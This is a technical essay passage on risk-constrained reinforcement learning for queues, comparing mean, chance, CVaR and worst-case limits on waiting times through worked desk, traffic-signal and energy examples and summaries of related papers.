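For any fixed ν, this too is an expected-cost constraint. If the inequality holds at any cut-off ν, the CVaR is within 40 minutes, but a policy that meets the limit can still fail the inequality at a poorly chosen cut-off. If the desk serves people in order of arrival, the left side of the formula is 180 at ν = 0, 44.4 at ν = 20, 38.9 at ν = 29 and 43.3 at ν = 40. A designer who tried only ν = 20 would wrongly conclude that the desk exceeds the limit. Searching over ν along with the policy avoids this error. Chow and colleagues prove that this joint search has the same best policy as the original CVaR problem. Their proof concerns the total cost of an episode, but it uses only the formula, so it also applies to individual waits.

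| Limit on | Charge while a person waits | Total for a wait of W |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 per minute | W |
| Second moment | Current age, per minute | W²/2 |
| Share over $w_0$ | 1, once, as age passes $w_0$ | 1 if W > $w_0$, otherwise 0 |
| CVaR | 1 per minute past age ν | $(W-\nu)^+$ |

All four constraints limit an expected cost. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) describes standard constrained learning as neutral to rare but catastrophic violations, because it satisfies its constraints in expectation. This is true for whichever cost the designer has chosen, but the designer can choose a different one. The protection a person in line gets depends far more on the shape and unit of that cost than on whether the constraint is "expected".

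Because the chance constraint averages over both streams, it doesn't limit how late people are divided between them. It allows about 65 late people a day in total, and nearly all of them could come from the desk's second stream, which has 72 arrivals a day.

### The job that is already late

A threshold also gives the controller an incentive to make late jobs wait even longer. Suppose the threshold is 30 minutes and a computer has two jobs in line that each need 5 minutes. Job A has waited 31 minutes and job B has waited 29. If A goes first, B starts after waiting 34 minutes and both jobs are late. If B goes first, it starts on time, and A, which was late anyway, starts after 36 minutes. A controller under a chance constraint therefore serves B first, because only one job is then late.

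If another job of age 29 is in line five minutes later, the same comparison puts that job ahead of A too. A has already incurred its charge, so delaying it further adds nothing.

Under CVaR with a cut-off of 30 minutes, the first order gives 1 + 4 = 5 minutes past the cut-off and the second gives 0 + 6 = 6, so the controller serves A. The difference is small because B would soon pass the cut-off too. If B had waited only 20 minutes, the totals would be 1 and 6 minutes.

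A limit on the share of long waits gives staff at a busy desk a strong incentive to neglect people who are already late. When staff serve people in order of arrival, 4.5% wait over 30 minutes. If staff instead cross off everyone whose wait reaches 30 minutes and never call them, the standard formula for a queue with a fixed limit on patience gives a late share of 0.47%, or about six people a day. The share falls almost tenfold because nobody waits behind a person who is already late, but those six people are never served. Serving in order of arrival would violate a limit of "at most 1% over 30 minutes", but this policy would meet it. If staff called late people only when nobody else was waiting, the share of late people would be nearly as low, and many of them would wait for hours. Hospitals and call centres with percentile targets have faced the same incentive.

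A CVaR limit prevents the controller from leaving late people unserved forever. Each of the six would add 1 to the charge for every minute they wait, so the average would eventually exceed any limit. Adding thresholds to the chance constraint also helps, for example at most 5% of waits over 30 minutes, 1% over an hour and 0.1% over four hours. But each threshold adds only a single charge, so once a person has passed the last one, the controller again has no reason to serve them.

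### Inside the worst 5%

Under CVaR, the charge is 1 per minute for anyone past the cut-off, whether they have waited 31 minutes or 300. If the controller must leave one of two such people in line for another five minutes, the charge is 5 whichever one it picks. CVaR therefore behaves like a mean within the tail, and serving the newest first or neglecting a small stream can again produce very long waits.

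Suppose the limit on the 95% CVaR is 40 minutes, and most people in the worst 5% wait 30 minutes. The limit would still allow 1% of arrivals, 13 people a day, to wait 80 minutes each, or a single person a year to wait 164 days. The desk has 473,040 arrivals a year, so the worst 5% contains 23,652 people. If all but one of them wait 10 minutes less than the limit, the remaining person's wait can exceed it by the sum of those differences.

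There is still a definite guarantee. For any wait a that exceeds the limit d,

$$P(W \ge a) \;\le\; \frac{(1-\beta)\,d}{a}.$$

This is Markov's inequality applied to the tail. With β = 95% and d = 40, at most 2/600 of people, or 0.33%, can wait ten hours, whereas a mean of 9 minutes alone allows 1.5%. For waits above 40 minutes, the CVaR limit gives the same bound as a 2-minute limit on the mean. The desk could not meet that 2-minute limit even by serving the shortest job first, which gives a mean of 3.2 minutes.

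A separate CVaR limit for each stream would protect the small groups, as separate limits on the mean do, but evidence about small streams accumulates slowly. A stream that makes up 0.1% of arrivals adds one person to its own worst 5% about every 15 days.

### Limits on the total for a day

Most learning methods for CVaR and chance constraints limit the total for an episode, such as a day's person-minutes of waiting. This may not protect an individual, like the first arrival who was never served. Such a limit is also harder to enforce, because the penalty depends on a total that is unknown until the episode ends.

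Suppose the cut-off is 1,500 person-minutes. At four o'clock on two days, the same people are in line with the same ages, but the total so far is 900 on the first day and 1,490 on the second. Another 20 person-minutes add at least 10 to the second day's excess over the cut-off, but nothing to the first day's if that day ends well below 1,500. The best decision may differ even though the queues are identical, so the policy has to depend on the running total.

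Chow and colleagues add this to the state as a remaining allowance, which starts at ν. After each step, the program subtracts that step's cost and divides the remainder by the discount factor to express it in the next step's terms. At the end of the episode, the program adds a penalty of λ/(1 − β) for each unit by which the allowance is below zero. For fixed ν and λ, the problem then becomes an ordinary one that standard methods can solve. Chow and colleagues cite work by Bäuerle and Ott showing that an optimal policy needs only the time, the current state and the accumulated cost, and that it need not choose at random. When the unit is the individual, a person's age already records the accumulated cost, because it is the running total of their own wait.

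CVaR over episodes is also *time-inconsistent*, meaning that a plan with the lowest CVaR in the morning may no longer have it at noon, even if nothing unforeseen has happened.

Suppose a clinic's computer fails on 4% of mornings, and on all other days the total wait is 1,000 person-minutes. After a failure, staff can switch to paper, for a certain total of 2,200, or attempt a repair, which leads to a total of 1,000 with probability 90% and 3,000 with probability 10%. They want the lowest 95% CVaR of the daily total. Before opening, the calculation is:

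$$\text{paper: } \frac{4 \times 2{,}200 + 1 \times 1{,}000}{5} = 1{,}960, \qquad \text{repair: } \frac{0.4 \times 3{,}000 + 4.6 \times 1{,}000}{5} = 1{,}160.$$

The staff therefore plan to attempt repairs. But once the computer has failed, the worst 5% of repair outcomes all total 3,000, while paper gives 2,200, so a fresh calculation favours paper. In the morning, the worst 5% of days included every failure, even those that ended in a successful repair. After the failure, the worst 5% includes only unsuccessful repairs.

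One solution is to keep the morning's cut-off, as the method of Chow and colleagues does within an episode. The best cut-off for the repair plan is 1,000. After a failure, the mean excess over 1,000 is 200 for a repair and 1,200 for paper, so staff who keep the cut-off also keep to the plan. The other solution is to recalculate the risk at every decision, an approach that Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025) trace to Ruszczyński in *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*. This approach values a repair at 3,000 as soon as the computer fails, so the morning figure for the repair plan becomes (4 × 3,000 + 1,000)/5 = 2,600, and staff choose paper from the start. Their decisions are then consistent, but 2,600 is not the CVaR of the daily total under either plan, so it would be hard to explain as a public target.

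The same reversal doesn't arise for individual waits once ν and λ are fixed, because each minute past the cut-off adds the same penalty whenever it occurs.

### Learning under a tail limit

The basic algorithm of Chow and colleagues adjusts a policy, a cut-off ν and a multiplier λ together. Each round has four steps:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and record each total cost.
2. Raise ν if more than 5% of the totals lie above it, and lower ν if fewer do.
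3. Make actions from cheap episodes more likely and actions from expensive episodes less likely. An episode above the cut-off counts as more expensive by 20λ times its excess.
4. Estimate the CVaR as ν plus 20 times the mean excess. Raise λ if the estimate is above the limit, and lower it otherwise.

For example, suppose the limit is 1,500, ν is 1,400, and 8 of 100 simulated days exceed 1,400 by a combined 800. Since 8% is more than 5%, ν goes up. The mean excess over all 100 days is 8, so the estimated CVaR is 1,400 + 20 × 8 = 1,560. This is above the limit, so λ also goes up.

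The cut-off changes fastest and the multiplier slowest, so each update can treat the slower quantities as nearly constant. Chow and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges with probability one to a locally optimal policy, meaning one that no small change would improve. The proof requires every episode to end within a fixed number of steps, so the designer of a desk that never closes would have to split its operation into episodes. Only the 8 days above the cut-off contribute to the tail penalty, which is one reason the tests used 500,000 episodes or more.

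The version for a chance constraint needs no cut-off. It adds the same penalty, λ, to every episode that reaches the threshold, however far the episode exceeds it. As with the two jobs, the constraint therefore gives the controller no further reason to keep waits short once a day's total has reached the threshold.

One of their experiments shows this kind of damage. A buyer has 20 periods in which to accept a price that randomly doubles or halves, and pays a small charge for each period of delay. The limit was 3, either on the 95% CVaR of the total cost or as a threshold that the cost may reach in at most 5% of episodes. With their *actor-critic* algorithms, which also learn to predict future costs, the results over 10,000 simulated purchases were:

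| Limit during training | Mean cost | 95th percentile | 95% CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.11 | 3.22 | 3.33 |
| Chance constraint | 1.82 | 2.30 | 4.01 |
| CVaR | 1.34 | 1.29 | 2.21 |

With the actor-critic algorithm, the chance constraint brought the 95th percentile below 3, but the mean of the worst 5% (the CVaR) was higher than without a limit. This policy also had the highest mean cost of the three, so it may simply have been a poor solution. With the four-step algorithm, by contrast, the chance-constrained policy had a CVaR of 2.06, compared with 4.46 without a limit.

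The CVaR policies stayed well below their limit of 3, at 2.0 to 2.2. Chow and colleagues attribute this to local optima, so some of a trained controller's conservatism can come from the training rather than the limit.

Their second experiment is closer to a limit on individuals, because each episode follows one visitor to a website through 15 opportunities to click on an advertisement, in a simulator built from real visitor data. With the four-step algorithm, a CVaR limit raised the mean discounted number of clicks among the worst 5% of visitors from 0.04 to 0.13 and lowered the overall mean by 28%. With the actor-critic algorithm, the mean for the worst 5% rose from 0 to 0.14, but the overall mean fell by 56%. A designer can't give each person in a queue a separate episode in this way, because serving one person delays the others, while showing an advertisement to one visitor takes nothing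 from another.

A learner under a CVaR limit may also fail to find any useful policy. McCarthy and colleagues trained agents in a small maze with two routes to a goal. The short route had a low cost on average but a small chance of a very high one, and the long route had a fixed cost within the limit. An agent without risk aversion took the short route. When the chance of the high cost was small enough, an agent trained with a CVaR limit never reached the goal by either route. McCarthy and colleagues think this agent overestimated the cost of the long route because it had explored too little. Their own method uses optimistic estimates of both reward and cost during exploration, so it favours actions that might turn out well, and it learned to take the long route. In a queue, a controller that avoids every risky choice may itself cause long waits by leaving people in line.

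### Limits on the worst time steps

Two recent methods take the tail over time steps, which avoids the need for a running total. Lee and colleagues work with *optimized certainty equivalents*, a family of risk measures. For a loss Z, they have the form

$$\inf_t \big\{\, t + \mathbb{E}[g(Z-t)] \,\big\},$$

where the function g sets how heavily losses above or below t count. If g(u) is 20 times the positive part of u, the result is the 95% CVaR, and t has the role of the cut-off ν.

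Z is the loss at a single randomly drawn step, with later steps less likely to be drawn. For a fixed t, the problem is again an ordinary expected-cost problem with an altered reward. Their algorithm therefore adjusts t and λ in an outer loop and trains a policy with any standard method in an inner loop. The Lagrangian form gives the exact answer if, for every t in some region around the best one, some policy meets the constraints with room to spare; otherwise the answer is approximate. A designer doesn't know this region in advance and has to search for a suitable t.

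How much this would protect people in line depends on the cost assigned to each step. If the cost is the queue length, a car stuck at a junction adds only 1 to each step's cost, however long it waits. If the cost is the longest current wait, a CVaR limit caps the average of that wait over the worst 5% of steps, and a car that never leaves will eventually violate the limit. Discounting weakens this protection less than it weakens a limit on the mean. At a discount factor of 0.99, the steps from 500 onwards have a combined weight of 0.66%, which is negligible in a mean but could make up 13% of a 5% tail.

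Lee and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots in four navigation tasks. A standard learner without constraints violated the safety rules for between 38 and 207 steps per episode, while the constrained agents had no violations in the last ten evaluation episodes. The reward fell from 24.3 to 2.6 in one task and rose from 0.9 to 2.4 in another. The comparison shows that the constraint worked, but it doesn't separate the effect of CVaR from the effect of an ordinary limit on the same cost. The method needs more computation, since every change to t or λ requires a nearly optimal policy for the new values.

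*Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) drops discounting and minimises the CVaR of the cost at a typical step in the long run. Its program learns from one continuous run and makes three updates after each step. First, it raises the cut-off a lot if the latest cost was above it, and otherwise lowers it a little. The sizes of these moves are set so that they balance when the right share of costs lies above the cut-off. Second, it revises its estimate of the long-run consequences of the action it took, using the Rockafellar–Uryasev charge at the current cut-off. Third, it shifts the policy slightly towards the actions it now estimates to be best. The policy changes more slowly than the cut-off, so that the cut-off can adjust to it.

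Wang and colleagues prove that both estimates follow the changing policy. They prove only that the policy itself converges to a locally optimal policy if it comes close enough to that policy late enough in training. The proofs also require the system to spend more than half its time in one particular state under every policy. A desk with a load of 0.9 is empty 10% of the time, and no other state is more common, so the theorem doesn't cover it. The method also stores a separate estimate for every state and action. With ten people in line, each with an age between 0 and 59 minutes, it would need estimates for about 340 billion combinations of ages.

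The experiments were much smaller. In a machine-replacement problem with six states, the new method found the best policy in all 30 runs under each of two cost distributions, while an earlier method found it in 28 runs under one and 29 under the other. But the initial estimates already favoured the best policy, and both methods found it every time from three other starting points, so the test barely distinguishes them.

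Wang and colleagues also point out that the long-run criterion is the same whether bad periods are isolated or clustered. For example, CVaR doesn't change if the worst 5% of the minutes in a year are 72 minutes every day or 18 days in a row.

### CVaR in place of a chance constraint

Designers in other fields often use CVaR because problems with chance constraints are hard to optimise. In *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs* (2006), Nemirovski and Shapiro replace such problems with convex ones whose solutions all satisfy the original chance constraint. In a convex problem, any solution that no small change can improve is the best overall, and efficient methods can find it.

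The lecture *Chance Constrained Optimization* derives CVaR in this way. The charge for a late person jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold $w_0$. Replace the jump with a slope that starts at some earlier age ν, reaches 1 at $w_0$ and keeps rising. The slope is never below the jump, so

$$P(W > w_0) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{(W-\nu)^+}{w_0-\nu}\right].$$

If the right side is at most δ, the chance constraint holds. Multiplying by $(w_0-\nu)/\delta$ and adding ν to both sides turns this condition into

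$$\nu + \frac{1}{\delta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(W-\nu)^+\big] \le w_0,$$

which is a limit of $w_0$ on the CVaR at level 1 − δ.

CVaR is convex, so averaging two timetables person by person never gives a CVaR higher than the average of their CVaRs. The same averaging can break a chance constraint that both timetables satisfy. Suppose one timetable makes five of 100 people wait 100 minutes each and nobody else wait, and another does the same to a different five. Both satisfy "at most 5% over 30 minutes", but a timetable halfway between them makes ten people wait 50 minutes each, so 10% are over the limit. The set of acceptable timetables therefore has gaps that can leave a search stuck. The 95% CVaR is 100 minutes for each original timetable and 50 for the one halfway between.

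The CVaR limit is stricter than the chance constraint it replaces. In a numerical example from *Chance Constrained Optimization*, the aim was to satisfy a set of conditions with 90% probability, and the CVaR solution satisfied them in 96% of new samples. At the desk, serving in order of arrival meets the chance constraint that at most 5% of waits exceed 30 minutes, but its CVaR of 38.9 minutes exceeds the substitute limit of 30.

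This argument for CVaR is weaker for queue controllers, because a CMDP method searches over policies, and choosing between two policies at random is different from averaging each person's waits under the two. A chance constraint on individual waits limits an ordinary expected cost, so if two policies satisfy it, a random choice between them does too. But a random choice can violate a CVaR limit that both policies satisfy. Suppose everyone waits 10 minutes under one policy, while under the other 2.5% wait 20 minutes and the rest don't wait. Both have a 95% CVaR of 10 minutes. If a coin toss each morning decides between them, 1.25% of people wait 20 minutes and 50% wait 10, which gives a CVaR of (1.25 × 20 + 3.75 × 10)/5 = 12.5 minutes.

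Wang and colleagues found the same effect in a model of energy storage whose best policy cycled through three storage levels. The average of the three separate CVaRs was 13.66, but the CVaR of all the costs together was 18.41. In a CMDP, then, the chance constraint is often easier to optimise than CVaR. The better reason to choose CVaR is that its penalty for a late person keeps growing until someone serves them.

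## Worst-case limits: when a maximum wait can be promised

A limit on every wait would rule out all the long waits described so far, but many queues can't meet one. At the desk with a load of 0.9, there is no upper bound on how many people arrive in a minute or on how long a service takes. Suppose the limit is an hour. There is a tiny chance that 100 people arrive within one minute and each need at least a minute of service. The desk could start only about 60 of these services within the hour, so dozens of people would wait too long, whatever order they were served in. If that chance is the same every day, this will happen eventually. The same argument works for a limit of a day or a week.

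A better order of service can't fix this. If two people need the same service time, serving the later arrival first makes the longer of their two waits longer. To promise a maximum wait, the desk needs spare capacity, a limit on arrivals or the right to refuse people.

Suppose the work arriving in any period of t minutes never exceeds 20 + 0.9t minutes of service. This allows a steady load of 0.9 plus bursts of up to 20 minutes' work. A busy desk removes one minute of work per minute, so the backlog never exceeds 20 minutes, and nobody waits longer than that if the desk serves people in order of arrival.

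With spare capacity, there is a limit even if the order is bad. If the desk works for L minutes without a break, at least L minutes of work must have arrived, so

$$L \le 20 + 0.9L, \quad \text{and therefore} \quad L \le 200.$$

The desk clears the line at least once every 200 minutes, so even a person it always ranks last waits no longer than that. With a steady load of 0.98, the limit is 1,000 minutes. With a steady load of 1, there is no such limit, although serving people in order of arrival would still keep every wait within 20 minutes.

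An appointment system can enforce a limit on arrivals, but a desk that accepts everyone who walks in can only hope that one holds.

### Turns of limited length

A traffic signal can limit how long any light stays red by giving each direction a turn in a fixed order. Alsaqabi (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning–Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections*, trained a controller of this kind in a simulation of a junction in Kuwait. The signal has four phases, each a set of movements that get green together. The controller chooses the length of each green, between 15 and 60 seconds, but can't change the order. A 3-second yellow follows every green. Between the end of one green and the start of the next for the same phase, there are at most three other greens and four yellows:

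$$3 \times 60 + 4 \times 3 = 192 \text{ seconds}.$$

This limit holds however badly the training goes, because the controller has no action that could break it. When Alsaqabi removed both the queue and the waiting penalties from the score, the average delay rose to 76.6 seconds, compared with 49.1 for a signal with fixed timings, but no red could last longer than 192 seconds. With the full score, the average delay was 27.2 seconds under typical weekday traffic, 46% less than with the fixed timings, so the controller could still reduce delay substantially under the limit on red. Alsaqabi reports average delays and queues but not the longest wait.

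Limiting the length of each red does not guarantee a maximum wait, because a long queue may need several greens to clear. Suppose one vehicle per lane crosses every 2 seconds during green, and a driver arrives just as the green ends, with 99 vehicles ahead in the lane. Each 60-second green lets 30 vehicles through, so the driver crosses in the fourth green, after about 16 minutes.

The controller could also give this phase only 15 seconds of green, enough for about seven vehicles per lane, while the other phases get 60 each. Each cycle would then last 207 seconds, and about 120 vehicles an hour could cross from each lane. If more arrive, the queue grows without bound, even though no red exceeds 192 seconds. To promise a maximum wait, the designer needs a minimum green and a limit on the queue as well as a maximum green. For example, if a driver has at most 20 vehicles ahead in the lane and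 at least seven cross per green, the wait won't be much more than 10 minutes.

### Serving whoever has waited longest

A timeout rule lets the policy choose whom to serve until someone has waited longer than a threshold. Suppose the desk with limited bursts uses a threshold of 30 minutes. When a person has waited that long, at most 20 minutes of work remains in the whole line. The desk then serves only people who arrived earlier until it reaches this person, so the wait is at most 30 + 20 = 50 minutes, compared with a limit of 200 minutes without the timeout.

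This freedom disappears when the desk has too much work. Suppose every service takes one minute, and a two-hour rush brings 1.5 people a minute, one from a first stream and half a person, on average, from a second. The policy prefers the first stream. Ignoring random variation, the rush develops as follows:

- For the first 30 minutes, the desk serves only the first stream, and the second stream's queue grows.
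- At minute 30, the earliest people in the second stream reach the threshold. Serving them takes half the desk's time, so a queue now forms in the first stream too.
- By minute 90, the desk has served everyone who arrived in the first hour. The next people in both streams have waited 30 minutes, so everyone it serves from now on is overdue, and it takes them strictly in order of arrival.

When the rush ends at minute 120, there are 60 people in line. If arrivals then return to 0.9 a minute, the line shrinks by only one person every 10 minutes. People who arrive at minute 420 are the first to wait less than half an hour, and they reach the desk at minute 450. The two-hour rush therefore suspends the policy for six hours.

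Throughout those six hours, the desk runs first come, first served, and the policy's intended benefit is lost. If the policy kept the mean wait down by taking short jobs first, the mean rises just when the line is longest. Where switching between streams takes time, as at a junction, the overrides can also use up capacity. A designer can avoid these problems by raising the threshold when the line is long, but then the maximum wait is no longer fixed.

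### Refusing work

Staff who may turn people away can guarantee a maximum wait even when arrivals are random. The staff who crossed off everyone whose wait reached 30 minutes did this, but left about six people a day unserved. If the staff know how long each service will take, they can save those same six people the half-hour wait by turning away anyone who arrives with more than 30 minutes of work ahead of them.

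If a system guarantees a maximum wait by refusing some work, the guarantee has to come with a refusal rate. *Cross-Layer Control for Worse Case Delay Guarantees in Heterogeneous Powered Wireless Sensor* (2014), for instance, proves a worst-case delay only for the data that the network doesn't drop, so a network could meet that guarantee by dropping nearly everything.

In *Efficient Algorithms for Renewable Energy Allocation to Delay Tolerant Consumers*, Neely, Saber Tehrani and Dimakis (2010) decide when a controller should refuse work by using a *virtual queue*, a number the controller stores that grows while work is left waiting. Their example is a wind or solar plant whose customers accept some delay. In each time slot, the plant has s units of its own energy to serve requests and can buy x more from outside. Buying has the same effect on the line as refusing, since it removes work that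 the plant can't serve itself. *Optimal CSMA-based Wireless Communication with Worst-case Delay and Non-uniform Sizes* (2014) uses the same virtual queue but drops jobs, at a penalty.

The real queue Q holds the requests in line, and new requests a join it in each slot:

$$Q(t+1) = \max[Q(t) - s(t) - x(t),\, 0] + a(t).$$

The virtual queue Z shrinks by the same amount of service, but grows by a fixed number ε in every slot in which the real queue isn't empty:

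$$Z(t+1) = \max[Z(t) - s(t) - x(t) + \varepsilon\, 1_{\{Q(t)>0\}},\, 0].$$

If the controller keeps Q below some $Q_{\max}$ and Z below some $Z_{\max}$, and serves requests in order of arrival, no request waits more than $(Q_{\max}+Z_{\max})/\varepsilon$ slots, rounded up. The proof takes three steps:

1. Suppose a request is still in line after D slots. The real queue was never empty in that time, so Z gained ε in every slot, or Dε in total.
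2. Z started at zero or more and ended at $Z_{\max}$ or less. Service must have removed the rest, so the plant served at least $D\varepsilon - Z_{\max}$ units.
3. It also served fewer than $Q_{\max}$ units, because that many would have cleared everything ahead of the request and the request itself. Hence $D\varepsilon - Z_{\max} < Q_{\max}$, and D is less than $(Q_{\max}+Z_{\max})/\varepsilon$.

With $Q_{\max}$ = 20, $Z_{\max}$ = 10 and ε = 0.5, for example, the maximum is 60 slots.

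Neely and colleagues keep both queues bounded by having the controller buy as much as it can whenever Q + Z exceeds V times the current price, and nothing otherwise. The designer chooses V. Once Q is above V times the highest possible price, the controller buys in every slot. If it can always buy enough to serve the largest number of requests that can arrive in a slot, Q can't rise any further. Z is bounded for the same reason.

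A larger V makes the controller wait longer for a low price. If the highest price is 1, at most 5 units of requests arrive per slot, and ε is 0.5, the longest possible delay is 51 slots for V = 10 and 91 for V = 20. Doubling V also halves the guaranteed gap between the average cost and the lowest possible average cost. In its basic form, the cost guarantee assumes that supply, requests and prices follow the same distribution independently in every slot. The delay limit requires only the bounds on arrivals, prices and purchases.

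The same method can guarantee a maximum delay for computing work that can wait, as in *Optimal Power Cost Management Using Stored Energy in Data Centers* (2011). It would also get a green for the single car stuck in a quiet lane. If each lane has its own virtual queue, the quiet lane's Z grows by ε in every slot without a green. A controller that chooses the lane with the largest Q + Z must therefore serve it eventually, even though its real queue never exceeds one car. The virtual queue is a rough substitute for the car's age. Neely (2013), in *Delay-Based Network Utility Maximization*, uses the age itself, scheduling by how long the packet at the head of each queue has waited, and also obtains a worst-case guarantee.

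The proof depends on serving requests in order of arrival within each queue. Its third step shows only how much work the plant serves, and if the plant served the newest request first, all of that work could go to new requests while older ones kept waiting. In *LIFO-Backpressure Achieves Near Optimal Utility-Delay Tradeoff*, Huang, Moeller and colleagues (2011) studied newest-first service in networks and proved a low average delay for all but a tiny fraction of the traffic, which is the fraction a maximum wait is meant to protect. Under Neely's guarantee, a learned policy can therefore safely choose which queue to serve, but it must serve the requests within each queue in order of arrival.

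### Putting the remaining allowance in the state

A policy can also learn to respect a hard limit if it can observe how much of the allowance is left. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) adds the remaining allowance to the state. This allowance starts at the limit d, and the program updates it after each step in the same way as Chow and colleagues' allowance for CVaR. Once it is below zero, the program replaces the normal score with a large fixed penalty at every step.

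If overspending carried an infinite penalty, even a tiny chance of it would make a policy's expected penalty infinite, so any policy with a finite expected penalty must stay within the budget with probability one. Sootla and colleagues use this to prove that if an optimal policy with a finite expected penalty exists, it is also the best policy under the hard limit. No such policy exists for a maximum wait at a desk that has random arrivals and refuses nobody, so the theorem doesn't apply there.

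Real training needs a finite penalty, so the guarantee becomes approximate. In a double-pendulum balancing task, raising the penalty from 0 to 100 reduced the number of runs with unusually high costs, but penalties of 10,000 and above increased it again. Sootla and colleagues attribute this increase to numerical problems. In a simpler pendulum task, every test run stayed within the budget, while some runs of controllers with a limit on average cost exceeded it. The tests used 100 trajectories for each of five training runs, and no failures in 500 trajectories is still compatible with a failure rate of about 0.6%. In harder navigation tasks, a few runs exceeded the budget.

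Including the remaining budget in the state can also make a policy less cautious, because without that information the policy has to be cautious all the time, even when it is far from the limit. When Sootla and colleagues removed the remaining budget from the state in the double-pendulum task, the policy left much of its budget unused and performed the task considerably worse.

Like other limits on daily totals, a single budget for the whole day would not protect individuals. And if the budget ran out at noon, the policy would receive the same penalty at every step until closing time, so serving people that afternoon would not reduce the penalty.

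To limit individual waits, the policy should instead observe the longest wait so far in each queue. If each queue is served in order of arrival, this is the wait of the person at the front, so one number per queue is enough to check the limit. The remaining allowance is the maximum wait minus this number. It rises when the desk serves the person at the front, so a policy that has broken the limit can still improve its score by serving the late person.

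The policy needs the oldest age in each queue, not just the oldest age overall. Suppose there are two queues, the limit is 60 minutes, and the person who has waited longest overall has waited 59. If the oldest person in the other queue has waited 5 minutes, the desk only has to start serving one person quickly, but if that person has waited 58, the desk must reach both within two minutes. The policy also needs the queue lengths. If ten people have all waited 55 minutes and each service takes a minute, they can't all start within the limit, so the desk has to begin serving such a group earlier.

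### How hard it is to find the best policy

Under a hard limit, the best policy can be difficult to compute. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan and Zhu, 2023) studies limits on accumulated cost that must hold at every moment with probability one. In one example, a car must never run out of fuel, however little it uses on average. Refuelling counts as a negative cost, so the total can rise or fall, like the oldest age in a queue.

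They prove that finding the best policy is NP-complete even with one state, two actions and no randomness. No known method solves every such problem in a time that grows only as a power of the problem's size, and most computer scientists believe none exists. The proof uses the *knapsack problem*, which is to choose the most valuable set of items that a bag can carry. At each step, the controller takes or leaves one item, with the item's value as the reward and its weight as the cost. With two or more limits, even finding a policy that meets them all is NP-hard.

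The difficulty depends on how many totals the controller has to distinguish. McMahan and Zhu give an exact method that is efficient when costs need only a few digits. Waiting times in whole minutes meet this condition, but each additional queue multiplies the number of combinations. If the longest current wait in a queue can take 61 values, from 0 to 60 minutes, four queues have about 14 million combinations and twelve have about 3 × 10²¹.

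Allowing a slight overrun makes the problem much easier to solve. In McMahan and Zhu's tests, the exact method took about a minute for a problem with 15 steps, while an approximate method that could exceed the budget by up to 10% took two seconds for 100 steps. To avoid any overrun, a designer can run the approximate method with a slightly lower budget, but even a small cut can sharply reduce the best achievable reward. For example, if a bag can hold 10 kilograms and the most valuable item weighs exactly that much, lowering the limit to 9.9 kilograms rules the item out.

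These results concern the highest-reward policy that respects the limit. A timeout rule takes almost no computation, and its guarantee holds whenever its assumptions about arrivals are met, but its reward may be well below the best.

McMahan and Zhu also prove that the best policy under such a limit never needs to randomise. If a random policy respects the limit, so does every choice it might make, and the controller can always take the best one. Under an expected-cost constraint, the best policy may have to randomise, going over the limit on some days and staying under it on others.

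*Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Gan and Mandal, 2026) proposes a limit between these two. After every history that can occur, it restricts the expected discounted cost from that point on. It would therefore forbid the desk's random draw between careful and fast days.

Policies that depend only on the current state can perform poorly under such a limit. In Gan and Mandal's example, a process begins in one of two states and then reaches a common third state, where one action brings a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. The limit allows this cost after only one of the two starting states. A policy that doesn't use the starting state can never take the action, while one that does can take it half the time. Finding a nearly optimal policy without memory is NP-hard. With memory, an approximate solution takes polynomial time, because the controller can summarise the history in two numbers,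 the reward and the cost it still has to achieve.

People in line would still need a limit on how long they have been waiting. Gan and Mandal's constraint applies to an expected future cost, so it allows long waits if they are unlikely enough, and it doesn't count time already spent waiting.

### A limit far out in the tail

A common objection to hard limits is that they make a controller too cautious, and Sootla and colleagues accept that they can be too restrictive for some applications. How restrictive they are depends mostly on where the designer sets the maximum. At the desk with a load of 0.9, if staff serve people in order of arrival and refuse anyone whose wait reaches the maximum, the standard formulas give these figures:

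| Maximum wait | People over it if the desk refuses nobody | Refusals needed to keep it |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 58 a day | 6 a day |
| 1 hour | 3 a day | 2 a week |
| 2 hours | 3 a year | 1 in four years |

The desk could promise everyone it serves a maximum wait of two hours with almost no change to how it runs. To promise a maximum of 30 minutes, it would have to turn away more than 2,000 people a year.

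Timeouts also become rarer as the threshold rises. If the desk serves the newest person first, a ten-hour timeout would override only about one of its roughly 1,300 daily decisions.

The table assumes a steady load, but real queues have rushes, so a maximum that rarely has any effect over a year may still force a desk to turn many people away on a bad day. In the two-hour rush with 1.5 arrivals a minute, a desk with a 30-minute maximum would have to turn away about 30 people during the second hour, a third of those who arrive in that hour. A desk with a one-hour maximum would reach its limit only as the rush ended.

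## What each limit costs in capacity and in data

To meet a stricter limit on waiting, a desk may have to take fewer people or serve them faster. The operator also has to record enough waits to tell whether the desk meets the limit. An operator with short records can't measure the tail well and has to keep further below the limit, which may mean taking even fewer people or serving them even faster.

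### Nine minutes under each limit

At a desk that serves people in order of arrival, with exponential services of 1 minute on average, the share of people who wait longer than t minutes is

$$P(W > t) = \rho\, e^{-(1-\rho)t}.$$

Setting this to 5% and solving for t gives the 95th percentile. Anyone who has already waited that long has another 1/(1 − ρ) minutes to go on average, so the CVaR is larger than the percentile by exactly this amount:

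$$q_{95} = \frac{\ln(20\rho)}{1-\rho}, \qquad \text{CVaR}_{95} = \frac{\ln(20\rho)+1}{1-\rho}.$$

Suppose an operator allows 9 minutes and applies this figure to each measure in turn. The highest loads at which the desk can comply are:

| Limit of 9 minutes on | Highest load | People per hour | Mean wait at that load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.90 | 54 | 9.0 minutes |
| 95th percentile | 0.705 | 42 | 2.4 minutes |
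| CVaR at 95% | 0.61 | 37 | 1.6 minutes |
| 99th percentile | 0.55 | 33 | 1.2 minutes |
| Longest wait | None | None | None |

The last row is empty because the desk can't promise a longest wait at any load unless it refuses people.

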